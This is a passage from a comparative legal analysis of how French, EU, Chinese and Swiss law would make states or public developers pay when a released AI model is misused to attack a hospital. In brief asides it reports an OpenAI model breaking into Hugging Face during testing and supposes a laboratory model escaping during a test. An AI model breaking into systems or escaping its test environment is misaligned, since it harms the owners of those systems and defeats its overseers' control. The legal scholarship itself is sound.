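The main attraction of liability for exceptional risk is that victims do not have to find out who skipped a test or show that a rule required it, and courts do not have to second-guess policy. The judges in *Thouzellier* accepted that the new method of rehabilitation was a good idea and still made the state pay for the burglary. This rule would remove the incentive that *Berkovitz* gives American agencies to avoid strict safety rules, since a ministry would owe the same amount whether its test plan was binding, optional or missing. It might also make testing less legally risky, although a test that revealed serious dangers would help victims prove that the risk was exceptional.

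Hauriou's strongest objection was that liability for risk was really insurance, which only a legislature should impose because it can limit the payments. He pointed to the French law of 1898 on workplace accidents, which courts had stretched within 20 years to cover a bomb falling on a factory from an aeroplane. Liability for munitions and police weapons has not grown without limit as he feared, because judges have kept the categories narrow. His fear is more justified for published model weights, because a ministry cannot recall a model the way the army could empty a fort after an explosion. Each new attack could bring another group of claimants for as long as people keep copies.

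The French rule would not solve the problem of proof either. Nobody disputed what had destroyed the fort or who had burgled the villa, but the hospital's patients would still have to show, without usage logs, that the attackers used the ministry's model.

The rule might also do less than a fault claim to make officials careful. The official who advised the court in *Regnault-Desroziers* had found definite negligence by the army and recommended a ruling on that basis. The judges based liability on risk instead, which let them avoid saying whether anyone had been careless. If Ramakrishnan is right that negligence suits deter partly by exposing internal decisions, a no-fault rule would lose some of that deterrent effect.

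Hauriou proposed that the state pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2022 study recommends the same order when a supplier's system causes the harm. This could encourage contractors to be careful, but a ministry that had built the model itself would have no supplier to pursue.

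## The EU Product Liability Directive and public bodies

French judges built their no-fault rule around dangerous activities. The European Union has a separate no-fault rule for defective products, which applies however ordinary the product is. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 version and settles an old doubt by making software, including AI, a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. (The original text had December 9, which the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed.)

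The directive does not exempt public bodies. But it applies only to products supplied or used "in the course of a commercial activity", and it is doubtful whether a ministry that gives a model away meets that condition.

### Which countries are ready

Member states must pass national laws to put the directive into effect by December 9, 2026, and many will miss the deadline. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill on December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

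A country that is late in passing the directive into national law could leave state developers more exposed to liability than private ones. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that people can rely on the clear and unconditional parts of an overdue directive against the state, but not against a private company. *Foster v. British Gas* (1990) extended this to bodies that provide a public service under state control and with special powers. In late summer, France had only a working group and consultations on its law. If a French agency launches a defective AI service before that law passes, victims could probably invoke the directive against the agency. Victims of a private company's service would have to rely on the older French rules, though courts must interpret those in line with the directive as far as possible.

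### How a claim works

A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or puts their name on it as its maker. A ministry that hires a company to build a model could therefore be liable alongside the company, and victims could claim the full amount from either. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, by contrast, the US government is not liable for its contractors' mistakes.

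A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. A developer cannot avoid liability by publishing a list of the model's dangers, because warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

This definition makes the families' claim harder in the hospital example, because the model did what its users asked. The recitals, the directive's introductory explanatory paragraphs, accept that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. But they also describe foreseeable use as "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and criminals' attacks on hospitals are not lawful, even though they are predictable. The families could reply that foreseeable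 use is only one factor, and that the public expects a powerful model to refuse such requests.

The families might do better by arguing that the model lacked the safety that the law requires. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. If a court counted that duty as a mandatory product safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, it would have to presume a defect once the families showed that the developer had broken it. As in *Berkovitz*, a binding rule about testing would help the victims a great deal.

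Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody used for work.

The families of the three dead patients could claim compensation, though national law determines whether this covers grief. The hospital could not recover its $40 million repair bill. Most of the Horizon victims' losses would not be covered either, because a false debt is a purely financial loss.

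The directive addresses the difficulty the Horizon claimants had in getting records from their opponents. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require the defendant to present this evidence clearly, which may mean compiling new documents. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose, or if the product obviously malfunctioned, as when a bottle explodes in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.

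A broader presumption applies when proof would be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity and add that claimants need not explain how an AI system works. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or more lenient national rules.

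These presumptions help most when the unknown fact is about the model's internal workings, and less when nobody knows which model the attackers used. The families would still need evidence that this model, rather than a similar one, was a likely cause of the shutdown.

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist at release, or that nobody could have discovered it with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so an agency could not plead ignorance of a danger that a standard test would have revealed. Countries can remove the second defence in some circumstances, and Finland has long done so.

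Neither the criminals' part in the attack nor the hospital's weak security would reduce what the manufacturer owed, because only fault by the victims or people they are responsible for can reduce it. Claims normally expire ten years after the product's release, which partly answers Hauriou's fear of liability without end. The period starts again when someone substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market. That person then counts as its manufacturer, so a company that retrained a public model and sold it would be liable for dangers it had added.

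### Commercial activity and open-source software

The directive does not define "commercial activity", and its recitals support both broad and narrow readings. Under one recital, supplying a product free of charge can be commercial, for example in a sponsoring campaign or when the product is made for a publicly funded service. Such supply still has "an economic or business character".

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to avoid hampering research and innovation. Under the recitals, putting such software in an open repository does not by itself place it on the market, and supply by non-profit organisations is normally non-commercial. The exclusion ends if the supplier charges a price, or asks for personal data and uses it for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

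The open-source recital does not mention governments. A government agency is both a non-profit publisher and funded by taxes. The strongest precedent on public funding concerns hospitals.

### Three hospital cases

In 1990 Henning Veedfald was due to receive his brother's kidney at a hospital in Aarhus, Denmark. Staff flushed the kidney with fluid made at another local hospital. The fluid was defective, and a blocked artery made the kidney unusable. The county that ran both hospitals refused to pay, relying on two defences in the 1985 directive. It argued that the fluid had never gone into circulation, because it had stayed within the county's own hospitals, and that the county had not made it for any economic purpose.

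The Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *Veedfald* (2001). It held that the fluid was in circulation once staff used it to prepare an organ for a patient, that making it was an economic activity even though taxes funded it, and that the hospital's work was not charity. The county had conceded that a private hospital would have been liable. The recital on publicly funded services now restates much of this reasoning.

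*Veedfald* covers a hospital that makes its own product. French law is stricter than the EU rules for equipment that a public hospital buys. After a ventilator failed in a Paris public hospital, the Conseil d'État ruled in *Marzouk* (2003) that hospitals are liable to patients for defective equipment even without fault.

The Besançon university hospital challenged that rule after a faulty heated mattress burned Thomas Dutrueux, aged 13, during an operation in 2000. It argued that EU law made the manufacturer responsible and ruled out no-fault liability for the hospital. In *Dutrueux* (2011), the Court of Justice held that the directive governs producers and does not cover a hospital that merely uses somebody else's product. France could therefore keep its rule, as long as the patient or the hospital could still pursue the manufacturer.

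The new directive likewise preserves national claims based on something other than a defective product, so French no-fault liability for dangerous activities should survive. A hospital that retrained a purchased AI tool on its own patients' records might become a manufacturer, because the retraining could count as a substantial modification.

### Three versions of the hospital example

If a public agency in an EU country releases the weights free of charge, as in the original example, the directive probably does not apply. If the agency withheld the training code or restricted how people may use the model, the families could argue that the model is not open-source, since the recitals describe software that anyone can freely use, modify and share. Even if they won that point, they would still have to show that the release was part of a commercial activity.

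*Veedfald* gives them an argument, since public funding alone does not make an activity non-commercial. The agency would reply that the Danish hospital used its fluid to provide a service to a patient, whereas the agency only published a file. The agency would have a weaker case if it sold technical support for the model, or if a partner company released the model to attract paying customers. The agency might also argue that weights are only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. That argument is less convincing because weights, unlike an e-book, determine how software behaves when it runs.

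The exclusion therefore protects an agency that publishes its model's weights, which it can never withdraw. This gives agencies a reason to publish weights instead of running a service, though probably a weak one where the treasury pays the damages. A country could still hold the agency liable under its own law. The exclusion makes sense because volunteers and universities publish software, including models such as Apertus, that they could not afford to insure. If a manufacturer builds the agency's free model into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the model's defects, not the agency.

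Suppose the agency keeps the weights and sells access online, and the criminals subscribe. The directive covers software however people access it, including over the internet, and charging a price is the clearest sign of commercial activity. An agency that charged only enough to cover its costs might cite the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products. According to the European Commission, this law also covers open-source software only when it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Under the act's recitals, charging a fee just to recover a service's costs, as public administrations may do, does not by itself make the supply commercial. That interpretation is for the purposes of the Cyber Resilience Act, however, and *Veedfald* supports the opposite conclusion for product liability.

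Causation would also be easier for the families to prove, since the agency might have logs of what the attackers asked for and the court could order it to disclose them. Because the agency could still update the model, it could not escape liability by proving that a defect in its software arose after launch. The main dispute would be over whether a model that helps criminals is defective.

In the third version, a public hospital's own engineers build an AI tool to manage its network, and criminals break in through a flaw in the tool. This is the strongest claim of the three. The directive counts people who make products for their own use as manufacturers, and under *Veedfald* it is no defence that no patient paid for the tool. Under the recitals, the manufacturer's liability stays the same when an attacker exploits a security vulnerability. The families would know whose tool had failed, so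 they would not have to identify one model among many. The hospital would be the defendant, so it would bear its own repair costs.

### Acts of public authority

A state that falls within the directive probably cannot plead immunity. Member states must ensure that national law does not limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, and the recitals rule out even a financial cap. A rule like the US discretionary function exception would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The Court of Justice is not known to have ruled on this point.

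The state's better argument is that the directive does not apply. An army that builds a targeting model, or a police force that builds one to identify suspects, is exercising public power and is not obviously engaged in commercial activity. The Court of Justice drew a similar line in competition law in *SAT v. Eurocontrol* (1994), when it held that an international body that controlled air traffic was not engaged in economic activity because its work was typically that of a public authority. A court could apply that distinction to AI, and a person whom the police model misidentified would then have to rely on national law.

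A claimant could argue that the product liability directive covers a state's acts of public authority because its drafters deliberately left out an exclusion for them. The EU's regulations on which courts hear cross-border civil cases, and which country's law applies to them, expressly exclude a state's liability for such acts. The directive excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions and non-commercial open-source software, but has no similar exclusion for the state.

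Most government-built models will fall between a hospital tool and a weapon. A tax office's chatbot, for example, provides a service but also explains obligations that the state can enforce. It would rarely injure anybody, and someone who paid the wrong amount of tax because of it would suffer only a financial loss, which the directive does not cover.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, alongside the product directive, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have kept each country's definition of fault but changed the rules of proof. It would have let courts order developers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed, in some cases, that the breach led to the system's harmful output. In its explanatory memorandum,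 the Commission said the rules might apply to state liability, since the AI Act imposes obligations on public authorities too.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its work programme that year, the Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on the text.

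The withdrawal matters most for victims the product directive does not cover, such as the hospital with its repair bill, people who suffer discrimination or purely financial losses, and the families when an agency has given its model away. They must rely on national law, and in most countries they have to prove fault without help from EU rules on evidence.

The proposal would have helped the families only modestly, however. The disclosure duty applied to high-risk systems, a category that does not automatically include general-purpose models. The presumption covered only the link between the developer's fault and the model's output, so the families would still have had to show that this model's output had shut down the hospital.

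Debate over AI liability returned after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate over who is responsible when AI agents cause harm during testing, before any commercial use. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development. Stanciuc reports that Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The centre-right opposes new rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who led Parliament's work on a package that weakened and delayed parts of the AI Act, argued that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

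The AI Act lets regulators impose fines, but it does not give injured people a right to damages. The Product Liability Directive gives them that right only once a product has reached the market or entered service. If a public laboratory's model escaped during a test and shut down a hospital, the laboratory could argue that the model had done neither. If that argument succeeded, the patients would again depend on national law.

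## China's State Compensation Law and its state-owned AI developers

Under the EU directive, courts decide when a state is acting as a business. Chinese law has separated the state's official and commercial roles since 1994, when the legislature passed the State Compensation Law. People harmed by a ministry, police bureau or other state organ exercising official power claim under that law, while those harmed by a state-owned company sue it in the civil courts, as they would a private company.

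China's best-known government-built models come from companies and a research institute that are subject to civil law, so the families in the hospital example would usually bring an ordinary civil lawsuit. They would probably have to prove fault, because in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to require it in AI cases unless a statute provides otherwise.

### What the State Compensation Law covers

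The legislature amended the law in 2010 and 2012, according to CECC's *State Compensation Law of the People's Republic of China*, and does not appear to have amended it since. The state compensates people only for the wrongs the law lists. The list for administrative bodies, translated in HRIC's *Articles 3 and 17 of the State Compensation Law* (2015), includes unlawful detention, beatings, unlawful use of weapons, and other unlawful acts that injure or kill. Another article covers property, including unlawful fines and seizures. Under a separate chapter on police, prosecutors, courts and prisons, people who are formally arrested and later cleared can claim even if nobody was careless, which would help a suspect misidentified by a police AI system.

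The hospital's patients would have to rely on the phrase "other unlawful acts". In 2022 the Supreme People's Court interpreted it to include failing to perform a legal duty, as well as physical acts that officials carry out in the course of their duties. Publishing a model could be such an act, but the families would still have to show that it was unlawful, and a careless decision that broke no rule might not be enough.

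Claimants normally apply first to the organ that harmed them, within two years of learning of the violation. The organ has two months to decide. If it refuses, offers too little or does not answer, they have three months to sue. They can also add the compensation claim to a suit challenging the lawfulness of the organ's conduct. The state charges no fees.

The law fixes most awards by formula. For a death, the state pays 20 times the previous year's national average wage, which covers funeral costs, plus living expenses for dependants who cannot work. At the 2024 average of 124,110 yuan, the basic sum is about 2.48 million yuan, or roughly $365,000. A civil court multiplies local urban disposable income by 20. At the 2024 national figure of 54,188 yuan, that gives about 1.08 million yuan. The families of the three dead patients could receive more than twice as much from a ministry under the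 State Compensation Law as from a company in a typical civil case.

The state pays one day's average wage for each day of lost liberty. Xinhua's *China establishes state compensation system* (2012) gives the daily rate as 17.16 yuan in 1995 and 162.65 yuan in 2012. By 2025 the rate was 475.52 yuan. In 2020 a court in Jiangxi province awarded Zhang Yuhuan, whom it had cleared of murder after almost 27 years in custody, about 3.39 million yuan for 9,778 days of lost liberty and 1.57 million yuan for mental harm.

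Compensation comes from public budgets, but the state organ that pays it must recover some or all of it from any employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. As written, this rule gives Chinese officials a personal financial reason to be careful, which US federal employees do not have.

The law also leaves several gaps:

- It compensates only direct losses to property, so the hospital could probably claim its repairs but not the income it lost while it was closed.
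- It has no punitive damages.
- Courts cannot hear challenges to acts of state in defence and foreign affairs.
- It does not cover defective public facilities such as roads and bridges. The drafters explained in 1993 that a badly maintained bridge does not involve the unlawful use of official power, so victims should bring a civil claim against whoever manages it.

The last gap could matter for AI because a ministry that runs a free medical chatbot is providing a facility more than giving orders. Under the drafters' reasoning, an injured user would sue in the civil courts.

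Foreigners can also seek compensation under the State Compensation Law, but according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020), China limits their claims if their own country limits those of Chinese citizens. The U.S. Federal Tort Claims Act bars claims over injuries outside the United States, so a Chinese court could cite it to reject a claim from a patient in Buffalo.

### The state's AI companies and the Beijing Academy

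China Telecom, one of the three big state-owned telephone operators, develops the TeleChat models through an AI subsidiary and has published the weights of several. In 2024 it announced a trillion-parameter model that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Its larger rival, China Mobile, builds the Jiutian models and sells them to industries and government bodies.

Under the Civil Code, each of these companies is a legal person, liable for its debts with its own property. The state, as a shareholder, can lose only what it invested. China Telecom could easily pay for the harm in the hospital example, since the $40 million in repairs is less than 1 percent of its 2024 profit of about 33 billion yuan. But if its AI subsidiary released the model, the families would have to sue the subsidiary, and they could hold the parent liable only by showing that it had abused the subsidiary's separate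 status or was itself at fault.

A state-owned company is less independent of the state in practice than in law. The Communist Party chooses the top managers of the largest state firms. The legislature is also revising the law on state-owned assets. The draft it first considered in April changes 71 articles and adds 32, according to Xinhua's *Draft revision to Law on State-Owned Assets of Enterprises* (2026). LexisNexis' *NPC Standing Committee Seeks Comments on Law on State-owned Assets of Enterprises* (2026) lists Party leadership first among the main changes. If officials pressed a company to release a model early, the families would have a moral case against the state, but limited liability would still protect the state as a shareholder.

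The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit research institute, not a state organ or a company. The science ministry and the Beijing city government backed its creation in 2018. In 2021 it announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, and it has since published many smaller open models. As a non-profit legal person, it can be sued in the civil courts, and its backers are not liable for its debts. Unlike the operators, it has no telephone business to pay a large judgment, so it is closer to Shavell's judgment-proof injurer.

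### The Hangzhou and Nanjing rulings

In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which handles online disputes. He sued there, and the court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to Sixth Tone, or January 2026, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. Neither side appealed.

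According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, the court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company because a chatbot cannot make promises on its company's behalf by itself. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so strict product liability did not apply and the user had to prove fault and actual harm. He proved neither. The company had warned users about errors, and the court thought that checking every answer for accuracy was beyond current technology.

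The court rejected product liability because chatbots have no single purpose against which to test their quality, their answers are not usually very dangerous, and their providers cannot foresee or control everything they generate. These reasons are strong when a chatbot gives a wrong campus address but weaker when a model helps criminals shut down a hospital, because such a model is dangerous and its developer can test whether it will carry out an attack. The ruling also concerned an online service, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up control over it.

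In a different case, the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court ordered the operator of a search platform to apologise in writing to a man named Li, according to 中财网's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), a reprint from the *Workers' Daily*. Li had searched for himself on the platform and found an AI answer stating, next to his photograph, that a court had sentenced him to three years in prison for causing an explosion. He complained by email, but the operator did nothing. The court reasoned that the operator had gathered, processed and published the information itself, and so owed a higher duty of care.

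The two outcomes are consistent because both courts asked whether the provider had taken as much care as its control allowed. Both cases involved small harms. There is no known Chinese ruling on deaths or physical damage caused by misuse of a general-purpose model.

### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. The court explains in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) that it worked from existing statutes because China has no dedicated AI law yet. The guidance is not a formal judicial interpretation, and judges cannot use it as the sole legal basis for a ruling, but lower courts are likely to follow it.

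Article 3 requires fault unless a statute provides for no-fault liability or presumes fault. Courts judge fault by how autonomous and transparent the system is, how serious and widespread its risks are, and what the developer did to prevent harm compared with what was technically possible. The last factor would help the families, since a developer that had planned a test could hardly claim the test was impossible.

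Strict liability still applies to AI products, and the guidance covers how to identify a defect in one. In 法治网's *规则转译* (2026), the law professor Sun Haoliang counts AI with a physical form, such as a self-driving car, as such a product. He excludes generative AI because it mainly produces information and does not directly injure anyone. His distinction suits chatbots that only produce information, but it is harder to defend for AI agents that act on computer systems, like the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, since an attack on a hospital's network can kill patients without any physical product.

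Under the notice rule for defamation and privacy, a provider whose model generates content that violates someone's rights is liable if it fails to act promptly after that person complains. The rule has little effect on open-weight models, because the developer cannot stop a downloaded copy from generating anything.

The guidance also helps claimants get evidence. If a company holds records and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contain. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026), a *Beijing News* commentary, calls unequal access to evidence the biggest difficulty in AI disputes and argues that the rule's value will depend on how courts use it. The rule could help the hospital's families show that the test was skipped, but not which model the attackers had downloaded.

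### The exemption for open-source developers

Under the guidance, if a developer gives away "some code modules" for AI development and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, courts may excuse it when someone else uses the modules to violate another person's rights. TeleChat and the Beijing Academy's models are obvious candidates for this protection.

The families could dispute whether the clause applies. Model weights are not clearly code modules, and a complete model is more than a part of one. The clause also appears among the articles on intellectual property, so the court may have meant it for copyright claims, not deaths. Even if the clause applies, judges "may" excuse the developer but do not have to.

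The requirement to explain safety risks may be the hardest to meet. In 虎嗅网's *最高法发布人工智能纠纷案件意见 开源AI软件责任豁免需满足功能与风险披露要求* (2026), the lawyer You Yunting examined the licences of leading Chinese open models. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 had short, standard disclaimers, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had a longer one. None described the model's risks, and he doubts that the disclaimers meet the requirement. He recommends that developers state a model's intended uses, known limits and potential for illegal use. Developers could reply that they disclose risks elsewhere, such as in technical reports, which the clause does not rule out.

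A developer that skipped the misuse test cannot describe the danger the test would have found. The exemption will reward testing if courts insist on a specific disclosure, but if they accept a general warning that any model can be misused, a developer will do just as well without testing. The warning condition in *Boyle* has the same weakness.

### The hospital example in China

Suppose the hospital is in Wuhan. If China Telecom's subsidiary or the Beijing Academy released the model, the families would sue that developer for negligence. The skipped test is good evidence of fault, but the developer would argue that the criminals are liable, because the Civil Code holds a third party liable for the harm it causes. The families would reply that when several people separately contribute to the same injury, the code requires each to pay a share. They would be more likely to recover part of their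 losses than all of them.

Since July 2024 victims have also been able to sue a company's directors and senior managers who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A manager who ordered staff to skip the test despite warnings could have to pay too. In this respect Chinese law treats the managers of a state-owned laboratory more strictly than US law treats federal officials.

Product liability would free the families from proving fault, but the Product Quality Law covers only goods made for sale, so it excludes most free downloads. The families would have a much stronger product claim if China Mobile had sold the hospital a network device with a built-in model and attackers had broken in through a defect in it.

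If a ministry built the model itself, the first dispute would be over which law applied. The ministry could argue that the State Compensation Law does not cover publishing research because it is not an exercise of official power. If that argument succeeded, the families could bring a civil claim, because the Civil Code treats state organs as legal persons and makes employers liable for their staff. If the State Compensation Law did apply, the families would need to identify a legal duty that the ministry broke. China's 2023 rules on generative AI regulate services offered to the public, and it is unclear whether publishing weights counts as such a service. As in the United States, much would depend on whether a binding rule required the test.

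The 2022 interpretation also covers crimes by third parties. If the criminals are missing or cannot pay, and an administrative body failed in a legal duty to protect or supervise, the court orders that body to pay a share that reflects its part in the harm. This rule is more generous than English law, but it applies more naturally to a police force that ignored an emergency call than to a ministry that published a model.

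| Developer | Whom the families sue | What they must prove besides causation | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom or China Mobile | The company that released the model | Fault, or a defect in a product it sold | That company |
| Beijing Academy | The academy | Fault | The academy, from its own assets |
| Ministry using official power | The ministry, after applying to it | An unlawful act or breach of a legal duty | The public budget |
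| Ministry acting as an ordinary publisher | The ministry, in a civil court | Fault | The public budget |

### Whether state bodies pay in practice

State firms do lose civil cases. In 2011 a court in Xuzhou ruled for Liu Chaojie, a China Mobile customer. The company had cut off his service because his prepaid credit had expired, although he still had money in his account, and it had not properly told him about the time limit. The Supreme People's Court later made the ruling a "guiding case", which lower courts are supposed to consult. This suggests that it does not want judges to protect state firms from ordinary claims.

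Individuals still do worse against state bodies than against other opponents. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead in Shanghai Courts?* (He Xin and Su Yang, 2013) examined 2,724 judgments and found that institutions fared better than individuals, with government agencies and state-linked companies ahead of other companies. A family deciding whether to sue faces these odds whatever their cause, but the results do not prove that judges are biased, since wealthy defendants hire better lawyers and settle the cases they expect to lose.

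Suing a state-owned company over a large disaster can be harder than suing one over a telephone bill. In November 2005 an explosion at a PetroChina subsidiary in Jilin sent about 100 tonnes of toxic chemicals into the Songhua River, and the city of Harbin shut off its water supply for four days. Peking University professors and students tried to sue for 10 billion yuan to restore the river, but a court in Heilongjiang refused to accept the case. The environment ministry fined the company 1 million yuan, the legal maximum at the time.

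The closest Chinese precedent for the hospital example is a train crash near Wenzhou that killed forty people on July 23, 2011. Lightning damaged signalling equipment, the system failed to show that a train had stopped on the track, and another train ran into the stopped one. A government investigation found serious design flaws in the equipment, which a state-owned institute had developed, and blamed the railway ministry for putting it into use without proper review.

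The families did not get a trial over those failures, so no court established who owed them compensation or how much. The authorities first offered about 500,000 yuan for each death, then raised the sum to 915,000 yuan after a public outcry. The local lawyers' association told its members to report requests for help instead of taking them on freely, and later apologised. The government punished 54 officials and managers. The families were paid quickly, but public anger influenced the negotiation more than the law did.

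Both disasters happened before May 2015, when China began requiring courts to register properly filed lawsuits instead of screening them first. New suits against government bodies rose from about 142,000 in 2014 to about 220,000 in 2015. Courts would now find it harder to refuse to register a suit from the families in the hospital case, though officials could still press the families to settle.

A trial might also do less to expose a state developer's mistakes than it would elsewhere. Chinese courts put about 19 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023. This decline matters if Ramakrishnan is right that publicity deters companies more than damages do. A state laboratory could also claim that its test records are state secrets. Managers in a state firm probably have more to fear from a Party investigation than from a civil judgment, but the families cannot start such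 an investigation or require it to publish its findings.

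## Models released by public universities

Like the Beijing Academy, public universities usually give their models away and have no product revenue to pay damages with. Whether they owe anything when a stranger misuses a model depends on the country and, in the United States, on the state. A Swiss federal university can be liable even if none of its staff were careless. A Texas state university would probably owe the patients in the hospital example nothing, and could owe at most $500,000 for all three deaths.

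### Apertus

On September 2, 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report that they trained it on text in 1,811 languages and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They published the weights, training code, intermediate versions of the model and scripts for rebuilding the data, so outsiders can check how they built the model.

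Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company that supports the Apertus project, announced that the model's Apache 2.0 licence would allow commercial use. Under that licence, the model comes without any warranty. In its model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*, the Swiss AI Initiative tells users to verify important information. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn of invented facts and toxic output, and advise using the model only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". Under the use policy of the Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership between ETH Zurich and EPFL, users also agree to indemnify both universities against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

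Under these terms, a hospital that used Apertus to plan treatment might have to cover ETH Zurich's losses if an injured patient sued the university. The terms do not bind the patients, who never agreed to them, and an indemnity from criminals has no practical value. In the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Apertus*, a participant asked whether the indemnity clause adds a restriction to an open-source licence. The answer could also affect whether the EU's open-source exclusion covers the model.

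The team ran safety benchmarks and separate spot tests for harmful behavior, which covered malicious and misguided use. It also listed the risks it had left out of scope. Nothing suggests that it skipped a planned test. Listing untested risks is good scientific practice, but a plaintiff could use the list as evidence that the developers knew of a gap and released the model anyway.

CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. This version also handles images and audio and is better at using tools, and increasingly capable versions are due to follow. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". The current version is therefore unlikely to be used to attack a hospital, but the same liability rules would apply to a much more capable one.

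### The Swiss Government Liability Act

The Swiss constitution (Swiss Confederation, 1999) makes the federal state liable for damage that its organs unlawfully cause in their official activities. The Government Liability Act (*Loi sur la responsabilité*; Swiss Confederation, 1958) sets out the detailed rules. A claimant must prove damage, an unlawful act by an official on duty and a causal link, but not that the official was at fault. The Act has no cap on damages and no exclusion for policy choices or injuries abroad, so a patient in Toronto could claim too.

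ETH Zurich and EPFL have their own legal personality, so a special article of the Act probably applies to them. If an independent institution unlawfully harms someone while carrying out a public task for the Confederation, it pays from its own assets, and the Confederation pays whatever the institution cannot. Victims of a state-owned company in Britain or China have no such guarantee. The institution that decided how much testing to do also bears the cost, up to the limit of its assets, whereas the US Treasury's fund pays most of the cost for federal agencies.

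The families in the hospital example would first apply to the university, which rules on the claim against itself. Under a Swiss federal ordinance, they could then appeal to the Federal Administrative Court. They could recover funeral costs and the financial support that the dead patients would have provided. Compensation for grief does require fault, so the skipped test would matter there. The university could also reduce the hospital's award if the hospital's poor security had contributed to the damage.

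If a public university sold access to its model, a court might treat the sale as private business. Ordinary private law would then apply, and it normally requires fault for liability.

### What "unlawful" means when strangers misuse a model

Swiss courts generally treat harm as unlawful if it violates an absolute right, such as life, health or property, or if it results from breaking a rule meant to prevent that kind of loss. The three deaths violate an absolute right. But when the complaint is that officials failed to do something, such as run a test, courts also require that the officials had a duty to do it.

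In the closest precedent, the Swiss army excluded a soldier from service in 2007 because of personality disorders but did not take back his pistol. In May 2011, facing eviction from his apartment, he shot two police officers with it and killed one. Two social insurers that were paying pensions to the dead officer's family claimed their costs from the Confederation. The finance department refused because it thought the army had broken no duty.

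The Federal Administrative Court's *Army should have called in service weapon* (2019), a press release on the judgment, explains why the court disagreed. Under an unwritten principle of Swiss law, anyone who creates or maintains a danger to an absolute right must take the measures needed to prevent harm. The army had left a gun with a man it knew to be dangerous, so its failure to take the gun back was unlawful even though he committed the crime.

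The families could rely on the same principle, because the university created a danger by publishing the weights and failed to take a protective measure by not running the test. The university would reply that the army knew which man was dangerous, while a university knows almost nothing about the people who download its model. The army also had four years to recover the pistol, but a university can prevent misuse of published weights only before release.

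Even if the release was unlawful, the university could argue that the criminals' conduct was serious enough to break the legal chain of causation. The pistol case does not settle that argument, because the court sent the remaining conditions for liability back to the finance department.

In misuse cases, the Swiss rule is closer to negligence than its wording suggests, because a court deciding which protective measures were necessary faces almost the same question as a British court deciding what reasonable care required. Under the Swiss rule, though, the families would not have to show that any particular person was to blame.

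Causation would be as hard to prove as elsewhere, except that the weights are public, so experts could run the skipped test after the attack and see whether it would have revealed the danger.

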